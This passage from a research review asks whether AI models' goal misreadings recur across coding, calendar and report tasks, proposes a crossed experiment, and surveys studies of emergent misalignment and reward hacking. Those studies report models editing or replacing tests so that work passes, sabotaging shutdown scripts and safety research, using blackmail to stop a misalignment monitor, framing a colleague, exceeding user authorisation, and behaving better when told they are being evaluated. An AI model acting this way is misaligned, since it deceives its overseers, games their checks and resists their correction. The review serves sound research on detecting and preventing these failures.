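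One training run isn't enough to show whether a system's failures are linked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It appeared consistently across seeds in only two of them. Anyone who trained a single copy of one of the other ten might have reached a conclusion that another seed would have reversed.

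If testers could find the internal cause, they could suppress it and see whether that stopped both the edited tests and the deleted meetings without making ordinary work worse. Detecting a similar internal signal in both tasks is much weaker evidence. Researchers often look for such signals with a probe, a simple detector that reads a property from a model's internal activity. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of the variance in such readings was attributable to the model. Testing more items could raise the readings' reliability from 0.018 to 0.021, where 1 is perfect, while varying the text around the items could raise it to 0.54. A probe that gives high readings in both coding and calendar tasks may therefore be responding to similar wording in the two prompts.

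### A crossed experiment

The following experiment is an original proposal, not a published study. It varies the type of ambiguity, the task family, the system and the repetition, and it crosses them, so that every system faces every type of ambiguity in every family several times. Three types and three families would give nine kinds of task:

| Type of ambiguity | Coding | Calendar | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
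| Visible sign or real state | Make the failing tests pass | Remove the clashes | Reduce the complaints |
| How far the request reaches | Delete the old functions (in this file or everywhere) | Cancel my meetings with Sam (this week or for good) | Update the prices (in this table or throughout) |
| Unstated requirement | Retry the payment (but charge only once) | Move the review to Friday (when everyone is free) | Summarise the complaints (without customers' names) |

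With 20 goals of each kind, 12 systems and five repetitions, the experiment needs 9 × 20 × 12 × 5 = 10,800 runs. The people who write the goals have to record what they intend by each goal before any system sees it.

Recurrence would appear as a system-by-ambiguity effect that holds across families. That means one system misreads a particular type of ambiguity more than other systems do, and the excess turns up in coding, calendars and reports alike. Suppose systems misread visible-sign goals at these rates:

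| | Coding | Calendar | Report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 10% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| System X | 30% | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| System Y | 70% | 20% | 15% | 35% |

Suppose also that X and Y are average on the other two types of ambiguity. They have the same overall score, but X's excess is 20 points in every family, while Y's comes entirely from coding, so only X shows recurrence. The other two types matter because a system that was poor at everything could also have X's row, but it would do badly on those types too.

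The experiment should include a clear version of every task, such as "move the clashing meetings to free hours and don't delete any". The main hypotheses then make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Ambiguous tasks | Clear versions | After training removes the misreading from coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One habit across families | One system has an excess on one type of ambiguity in every family | Few failures if the system had misunderstood; they may continue if it pursues something else | The misreading also becomes rarer in calendars and reports |
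| Separate causes | A system's excess in coding doesn't predict its excess elsewhere | As above, but separately for each family | Other families stay the same |
| General incompetence | One system does worse on every type in every family | It still does worse | Little change elsewhere |
| Badly worded goals | Most systems misread the same goals | Most systems improve | Other badly worded goals still cause trouble |
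| Slips | Misreadings rarely return on repetition | Occasional failures with no pattern | Little change elsewhere |

Similar designs already exist for other purposes. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) crosses models with prompts and test items to find which accounts for most of the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) crosses systems, items, judges and repetitions, and points out that the highest-order interaction can't be separated from noise with only one run per combination. For example, if System X misreads a calendar goal in its only run, that could be random error or a reaction specific to X and that goal.

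A few repetitions of each task are enough, and after that it is better to write more goals. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), the correlation between repeated scores on the same programming task ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. At a correlation of 0.6, five runs of one task give about as much information about a system's average rate as 1.5 separate tasks, and at 0.95 they give barely more than one task would.

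Repetition is also harder to interpret when goals are ambiguous. Graham and colleagues argue that a perfectly coherent model may give conflicting answers because a question has several reasonable readings or because the model has no preference between the answers. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both problems and asked each one 20 times. Leading models took an average of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. An assistant that deletes the meetings in two runs out of five may therefore be choosing between two readings that both seem reasonable. Testing it on the clear version of the instruction would show whether the variation stops. Graham and colleagues also dispute the analysis by Hägele and colleagues, and say that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size in the same data.

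The main weakness of this design is the small number of systems. With 12 systems, the correlation between their excesses in two families has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Near-duplicates reduce the effective number further, as they did for Ali, because two releases of the same model count as little more than one. Copies trained with different seeds would help, but usually only the developer can make them.

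### What could imitate or hide recurrence

Difficulty is the most obvious confounder. If the visible-sign goals involve harder work in every family, weaker systems will fail them everywhere and seem to misread goals habitually. The clear versions help identify these cases, since a system that can't move a meeting when told to do so is failing from lack of ability, not from misreading the goal. They can also change how we interpret alarming behaviour. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. The resistance largely disappeared when other researchers made clear that accepting the shutdown took priority over the task.

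Prompt wording can make a misreading appear to recur when it doesn't. If every task starts with "finish as quickly as possible", that instruction may push a system towards shortcuts in all three families, much as the shared examples pushed Llama-3-8B towards certain letters. Testers should write several versions of each prompt. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the versions have to keep the task, the content and the answer format the same. Averaging over them reduces the error from wording, but not the error from choices that stay fixed, such as the scoring method, so testers have to vary those separately.

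A grader that shares the system's error can hide recurrence completely, because it may approve both the deleted meetings and the edited tests. A grader that is unusually harsh on one system's style could instead make that system look bad in every family. More tasks don't solve this problem. Anand shows that with one judge, the reliability of a comparison between systems can never exceed

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

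The second term in the denominator measures how much judges disagree about which systems are better, and it doesn't depend on the number of test items. On MT-Bench, a widely used test of conversation, two judges scoring 30 items reached a reliability of 0.75, the same as one judge scoring 77. With one judge, no number of items would have raised reliability to 0.80. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of for a score, nearly removed this limit on reliability, but the answer they saw first then won 8.6 percentage points more often.

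For many tasks, a simple program is safer than another judge. It can check whether every meeting still exists, whether any test file has changed and whether the bank charged the customer once. The program can contain its author's misreading of the goal, but it applies the same rule to every system.

Testers also need to check the software between them and the model. When Anand asked judges to repeat their scores, an intermediate service at first returned stored copies of the earlier replies in 99.8% of cases, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. In the crossed experiment, the same fault would make every slip look like a stable misreading, and a shared random seed could make unrelated slips look like a common habit.

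### When failures are rare

If an assistant misreads 10% of goals, testers will soon have many failures to study. Many serious failures are much rarer, so testing may find none even if the system is prone to them. A system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent trials without a failure, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 trials with no failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

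Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record should change someone's estimate of a system's failure rate. Suppose the rate seems equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A clean record on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%.

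Joint failures are even rarer. Suppose an assistant misreads one goal in 1,000 in each of two families, and φ across the goals is 0.5, a strong link. It then misreads about one pair in 2,000 in both forms. A tester who tried 1,000 pairs would have a 61% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might conclude that the families were independent. The tester would need about 6,000 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

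A tester can work more efficiently by giving the assistant coding goals until it misreads some, then trying only the calendar twins of those goals. If φ is 0.5, the assistant should misread about half of these twins, so if it gets five out of five right, a link that strong is unlikely. Weak links are much harder to rule out. To show that the assistant misreads fewer than 1% of the calendar twins of misread coding goals, the tester would need about 300 misread coding goals with no misread twins, and finding them would take around 300,000 coding tasks.

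Testing with goals that are more likely to make the assistant fail greatly reduces these numbers. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure makes an unsafe system fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. Passing a single trial of that procedure is as informative as a clean record on about 4,400 ordinary prompts, on which the unsafe system fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%. If a procedure makes safe and unsafe systems fail equally often, its results can't help the tester tell them apart.

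This arithmetic assumes independent trials, but 10,000 runs of one assistant all come from a single training run. If 20% of training runs produce the habit, a developer who trains five assistants has a 33% chance that none of them will have it. The developer would have to train 14 to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the habit once or more.

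## Do models misread unclear instructions in the same way across different kinds of task?

No published study appears to have given one model matching unclear goals in different kinds of work and counted how often it misread both, as the crossed experiment would. But researchers have given models many incomplete requests, without training them further, and recorded what the models did. A model often fills the same gap in the same way each time, and some kinds of gap cause trouble in many kinds of work. It is much less clear whether a habit peculiar to one model carries over from, for example, coding to managing a calendar.

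### Default readings

When a request has several reasonable readings, a model often chooses the same one on every attempt. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote ten programs for each of a set of short programming exercises with incomplete descriptions. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten programs behaved identically. A model that chose between two readings at even odds would write ten matching programs only 0.2% of the time, and a model that chose one reading nine times out of ten would do so only 35% of the time. The models must therefore have had strong preferences on many of these exercises, though the preferred reading may have been the intended one.

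Different models often default to the same answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports on logic puzzles that have several valid solutions. On one set of puzzles with six solutions each, a model's most common answer made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers, compared with 26% if it had picked at random. Across all the puzzles of this type, including those with fewer solutions, any two of the three main models had the same most common answer on 63% to 81% of puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance. These answers aren't misreadings, since every solution is valid, but a default that most models share could make them all misread the same goals. In the crossed experiment, those misreadings would seem to come from a badly worded goal rather than from one model's habit.

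A default can also persist when it doesn't suit the user. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models followed building instructions from two speakers. One speaker left out details that were obvious from context, and the models used the context to fill them in 88.8% to 98% of the time. The other speaker meant her words literally, but the models still tended to choose whatever the context made plausible. Their default carried over from one user to another, though only within one kind of task.

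### Systematic and random misreadings

Only a stable preference can recur predictably. The bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues measured show why. If a model misreads a task with probability p, its average error splits into a systematic part (the squared bias) and a random part (the variance):

p = p² + p(1 − p)

If an assistant deletes the clashing meetings on 90% of attempts, its average error is 0.9, of which 0.81 is systematic. If it deletes them on 10% of attempts, only 0.01 of the 0.1 is systematic. Each attempt involves fresh random choices, so a chance deletion on one run doesn't affect the next coding task. The preference that makes the assistant delete meetings nine times out of ten can carry over. Random slips may still occur in both scheduling and coding, but only by coincidence.

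Hägele and colleagues also averaged batches of up to 32 answers from one model. The variance fell in inverse proportion to batch size, while the bias stayed the same. A tester can therefore repeat each task, average the answers to remove most of the random error, and compare the remaining error across task families.

Their finding that errors become more random on longer tasks doesn't show what happens when goals are ambiguous. They chose tasks with definite right answers, such as science questions and software repairs, and saw no serious fault in what the models' training had rewarded. They worry that if a training objective is badly specified, systematic errors would come to make up most of the models' mistakes as models improve, because more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

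### Gaps that cause trouble in many kinds of work

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested three models on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They drew up 20 requirements for each task, such as warning travellers about the weather, and wrote prompts that stated only half of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as the weather warning.

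When Yang and colleagues added health advice and lesson planning, models were again more accurate at guessing requirements that concerned format or always applied. So the kind of missing requirement matters in several kinds of work. The kind of requirement made a statistically significant difference to average accuracy and the choice of model did not, which suggests a difficulty that the models share. But the breakdown by kind of requirement combines the tasks, so it doesn't show whether a model that leaves out weather warnings also leaves out warnings about medicines.

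Not every omission in this study is a misreading, because Yang and colleagues kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important, and another user might not want it. A habit that recurs in one version of a model may also be absent from the next. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it.

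*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the crossed design. It includes 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work.

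Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and the experiment provided no reply. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points, so agents usually finished the work but broke a rule. Some of the drop in compliance is unsurprising, since half of the versions with unclear constraints didn't state the relevant rule.

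*AM-Bench* mainly compares types of gap, models and harnesses. These comparisons don't show whether a model that is unusually bad at handling unclear constraints is bad at it in both audio work and directory permissions. Regrouping the same runs by kind of work could show this.

Huang and colleagues also found that how often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. An agent's failure to ask may therefore depend partly on the harness. A tester who used one harness for coding and another for calendar tasks could mistake a difference between the harnesses for evidence that the model's failures are unrelated.

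Some wrong assumptions have a common form. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists cases in which models took the American meaning when the user intended the British one, the film when the user meant the radio programme, or the first win when the user asked about the second. A single habit of choosing the most familiar reading could produce all of these errors, although the last is not really a case of ambiguity, because the user specified which win. When models had to draw charts, however, they guessed which quantity belonged on which axis, and familiarity doesn't obviously explain that. The list comes from a qualitative analysis, so it doesn't measure how often any one model made each mistake.

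### Does the same model overlook gaps everywhere?

A model that notices missing information can ask for it, or at least decline to guess. If noticing missing information were a general ability, models that do it well in one kind of problem should do it well in others. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) removed one necessary fact from problems in logic, planning and school mathematics, mixed these with complete problems, and told the models to answer "not sure" if a problem lacked information. They report each model's results for each kind of problem, which allows a rough check. The table gives scores for four of the eight models. A perfect score is 100, and a model loses points both for failing to spot an incomplete problem and for answering "not sure" to a complete one.

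| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 61 | 1 | 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 11 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48 | 0 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 1 | 61 |
| Answering "not sure" at random | 42 | 42 | 50 |

Gemini had the best logic score of the eight models but the second-worst score on word problems, while GPT-4o did nearly the reverse. The rank correlation between the models' logic and word-problem scores is 0.05. It rises to 0.43 when the models reason step by step before answering, and falls to −0.45 when the prompt includes four worked examples. With only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the data neither establish a general ability nor rule one out. In planning, nearly all the models guessed. GPT-4o, for example, answered "not sure" to only 0.7% of the planning problems, although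 41.8% of the problems lacked a necessary fact.

Li and colleagues suggest that models may use different strategies for different types of problem. When models from 2024 and early 2025 had to choose which question to ask, they did worse on logic problems that required longer chains of reasoning, but the length of the chain made little difference in planning problems. The user's goal in these problems is clear and only a fact is missing, so the study measures whether models notice missing information. It doesn't measure which goal they assume when a goal is ambiguous.

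Some models have very fixed habits about asking questions in coding tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents either full or shortened descriptions of software faults and let them ask questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, even when the prompt said that questions were critical to success. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about 93% of the full descriptions, which needed none. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly decided whether to ask 89% of the time, compared with 74% when the prompt merely allowed questions. Models clearly differ in how they handle missing information, and the crossed experiment would need such differences, but every task in this study was a software repair.

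More recent agents still rarely ask clarifying questions, and how often they ask depends on the task. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports on agents that operated a computer for simulated users. When users wanted information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. When users wanted an action, agents asked in 78% of cases if the user had requested a review first, and in 16% if the user had told the agent to go ahead. Only 24% of all questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. Asking often is therefore poor evidence that a model notices missing requirements. On phones, even the best agent in *iPrefBench* (2026) asked for just 44.3% of the information it could get only by asking.

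Some models are more careful on puzzles. *Not What You Meant* (2026) describes 120 logic prompts that didn't specify how to interpret negation. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered "cannot be determined" when the possible interpretations led to different answers. These aren't the models that asked questions most often in *PersonaCUABench*, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Still, the same model could easily be cautious in one setting and not in the other, because admitting doubt in a puzzle has no drawback, while asking a question delays the user's work.

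Counting only failures can also miss guesses that happen to be right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews successful runs by browser agents that had to pick out an item from an unclear request. In 55 of the 64 reviewed successes by three of the agents, Terra, Gemini and Doubao, the agent chose an item while at least two still fitted the request. If an assistant guesses in both coding and calendar work but is luckier with calendars, a tester who looks only at outcomes will think the problem is confined to coding.

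The most closely related studies therefore suggest that when a request leaves out a requirement that applies only in special circumstances, or a rule about what the agent may touch, most current models are likely to miss it in many kinds of work. Nobody has yet shown that a model that misses more of these than its competitors in coding will also miss more of them elsewhere.

### Stating a meaning and using it

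The test for an adoption failure assumes that a system that can state a meaning can also use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. It was wrong more than a quarter of the time when asked whether something was an example, while guessing would be wrong half the time.

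In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, but correctly identified the mistake when asked. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

A tester who asked GPT-4o for the rule and then read the poem might record an adoption failure, although the model was probably not pursuing any other goal. o3's timer trick looks similar, since that model also recognised that its work wasn't what the user wanted. But the trick earned o3 a higher score, while GPT-4o gained nothing from the bad rhyme. Before concluding that a system is pursuing something else, a tester should check whether it can do the task with fully explicit instructions and whether the wrong result served some other goal.

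Models that were weak at one use of a concept were not always weak at other uses of the same concept. Qwen2-VL had the highest or joint-highest failure rate in all three uses. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest failure rate at recognising examples but tied with Qwen2-VL for the highest at editing them. Most of the other differences between models were small compared with the measurement uncertainty.

Newer models may have less of this problem. Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to judge examples it had written itself, and scored its inconsistency from 0 (none) to 1 (no better than chance). GPT-4o scored 0.64, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.03.

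### Agents that exceed their scope

Agents tested in 2026 exceeded their users' authorisation in several settings. In *AM-Bench*, they broke unclear restrictions in many kinds of computer work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports similar behaviour in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. Five agent set-ups, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, received instructions based on real incidents. They acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction didn't identify it clearly. Their behaviour changed only slightly when there were signs that a mistake would affect a large part of the system. They went further than the user had asked mostly when working with the controls of running systems.

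Such cases suggest a general tendency to act without asking, but they can't establish that one agent's failures have a common cause. The agents had different instructions and permissions, and an unclear target could have caused one failure and an unstated rule another. A list of incidents also leaves out the times an agent followed its instructions. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its scope in each of 20 settings, it will do so in three or more of them about 7.5% of the time. Among 20 such agents, one or two would seem to have a general habit, and people would probably hear more about those than about the others. To find out whether the habit is real, a tester would have to give the same agent the same permissions in every setting and count how often it exceeded them and how often it stayed within them.

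## Does a wrong goal learned on one task spread to others?

Researchers can train a wrong goal into a model on one task and test the model on tasks that the training left out, instead of looking for failures that occur together. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025. Models that learn to cheat on one task often cheat on others, and some also start behaving badly in ways that have little to do with cheating. But most of their answers usually stay normal, and some models hardly change.

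### When skill carries over and the intended goal doesn't

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early example of goal misgeneralization, in which a game-playing agent ran to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin. The agent was still skilled in new levels but didn't pursue the intended goal. Shah and colleagues widened the definition to cover any kind of machine learning.

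*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent that predicts and scores the results of its actions. If the scoring is biased, better predictions make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

In the coin game, the wrong goal carried over to new levels, but those levels were all part of one game. Language models do many kinds of work, so researchers can test whether a wrong goal learned on one kind of work also appears in others.

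### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code, which the users hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't warn them about. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

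The study had two controls. Some models learned from secure answers to the same requests. Others learned from the same insecure code, but the users in those examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned. The second control shows that the effect depends on what the user asked for as well as on the code.

Most of the affected model's answers were still normal. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, it was 6%.

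Schreiber and Goldstein also used a larger test of their own, in which models completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The completion from a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code was "end the friendship", while the completion from a copy trained on insecure code was about tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o's misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on this test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception.

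Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model). On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek's insecure-code copies scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than its secure-code copies, and Qwen's scored 1.0 and 1.2 points worse. Larger models were generally affected more, but size can't fully explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that one of the two most affected models in the original study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, has only 32 billion parameters.

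Whether misalignment spreads also depends on the training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which the model Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but showed it at a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. When they trained their own 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. Their test includes sentences about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training, so this result is less surprising. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on general questions.

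Even within one bad dataset, some examples have much more influence than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another 5% produced 20%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length accounted for most of the apparent effect when a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

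A model can also learn a narrow bad habit without it spreading to other tasks. In the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before the misalignment appeared. Stopping training early therefore kept most of the bad habit but avoided the spread. An assistant might learn to edit tests in its first weeks of training and get no worse at calendar tasks until much later.

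### Cheating that leads to more cheating

Writing insecure code and praising Nazis have little in common as misreadings of a goal. Experiments on reward hacking are closer to the assistant that edits tests and then deletes meetings, because in both training and later evaluations the model can satisfy a measure without doing the work.

*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), trained models on invented conversations in which the assistant cheats at low-stakes tasks, many of which don't involve computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the trained models also cheated on new tasks, including more realistic ones. Some, though not all, also became broadly misaligned. Training on very similar conversations without the cheating didn't cause this broad misalignment.

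*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured whether gaming coding tasks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) spread to each other. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy raised its code-gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. This resembles a misread goal recurring across tasks, since flattering a user and fooling a test draw on different skills. But before-and-after rates alone don't show how much of each increase came from learning to cheat rather than from other effects of the training.

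Other results cover only programming tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in a small test environment also cheated on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and, less often, on harder problems from LeetCode. The lower rate on LeetCode may reflect the difficulty of cheating successfully on harder problems rather than a weaker tendency to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of coding tasks with flaws that the models could exploit. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. The models weren't told about the flaws but soon found them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success.

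Both models then tried to cheat much more often than their untrained versions on tasks left out of the training, including a game against the chess program Stockfish. The cheating spread beyond coding, but only to a limited extent. In a maze task, for example, the model could have searched the computer for the file that calculated its score and exploited it. It rarely searched, though it succeeded when it did.

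Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks, with only a slight drive to use them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, interprets the spread more broadly, as a shift from exploiting one loophole to pursuing whatever signal is easiest to score on. A general drive should increase cheating wherever there is a score to game, while a set of tricks should help mostly where those tricks still work. The uneven results favour the set of tricks, at least for these two models. On that view, an assistant that edits tests might never try deleting a meeting, because none of its tricks applies to a calendar.

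### From cheating to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2025, used the company's real training tasks. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before the tests could run. They put this information either in the model's instructions or in invented documents in its training data, then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims.

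Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) made their own version with the open model Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. They then tested how the model behaved in conversations and in two office scenarios. Misalignment rose with cheating during training, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Training on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed didn't raise misalignment either, which rules out reinforcement learning on code alone as the cause.

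Golechha, Black and Bloom got a weaker result at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. As a control, they repeated the training with the cheats disabled. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved after reading documents about the cheats and then learning to use them. Two copies of each model differ only in their random seed.

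| Model | General questions from the insecure-code study | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first copy | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second copy | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first copy | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second copy | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the monitor scenario, the model learns that its company will soon switch on a system that can detect misalignment, and has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In the other, the model is a trading assistant whose role the company will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can fabricate the evidence.

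For both Olmo models, the rate of framing rose significantly compared with the controls, but the overall increase was less clear for the 7B model because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. In a different set-up, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became significantly less misaligned after learning to cheat. Golechha and colleagues also found that some of the original grading had counted gibberish, confusion and philosophical discussion as misalignment in small models, so they made the grading stricter.

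Yudelson and Ivanov ran six of Anthropic's tests and found almost no broad misalignment. Both of their models did become misaligned when trained directly on bad examples instead of by reinforcement learning. Their result may differ from those of other studies because nobody had told these models about the cheats beforehand. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that reading about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. This explanation is still a guess, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and training settings. Researchers who train a model to cheat and see nothing else change may be less likely to publish, in which case the published studies overstate how often cheating leads to anything worse.

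### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A model may behave well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

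They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the usual general questions, sometimes with an instruction to write the answer inside a piece of Python code:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, answer in code | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, answer in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
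| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Testing with only the plain questions would have missed that the bad habit had spread. The same was true of the control with a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note that the material was for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure with the note was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note.

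Further training on good examples reduces this problem but may not remove it. After being trained on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code still misbehaved about ten times as often with the code format as without it, though the rate was only 0.41%. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier found misalignment that depended on context in a model after safety training.

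These results complicate any test for recurrence. An assistant that learned to edit tests might handle an ordinary calendar request correctly but delete meetings when the calendar arrives as a data file that looks like code. The habit would then have spread to a new kind of work, but only where the input resembles code, so a test using only ordinary requests would miss it. Testers could also miss the habit because models may behave better when told they are being evaluated. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned model this reduced its misalignment more than telling it to act ethically, although the samples were small.

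### Inoculation prompting

If the user's request changes what a model learns from insecure code, developers can use requests to control what it learns from other bad examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour during training, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model picks up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model wrote in capitals but in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so the model learned only the capitals as a habit.

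Tan and colleagues then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without it, the models still wrote insecure code but were much less misaligned elsewhere. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also reduced this misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention the errors did not.

Their explanation is that an instruction makes the examples less surprising. Suppose a model would write a certain piece of insecure code 1% of the time after an ordinary request and 60% of the time after an instruction to be evil. Without the instruction, training has to raise the 1% a long way, and one way to do that is to make the model more malicious in general. Training has to change the model much less when the instruction is included, because the probability is already 60%.

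Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method to prevent the narrow habit itself. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed the one visible test by giving its expected answer but failed on everything else. When the training prompts asked for that kind of program, the finished model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. The instruction to be evil had left the insecure code in place, but in both cases the behaviour that the instruction described spread less.

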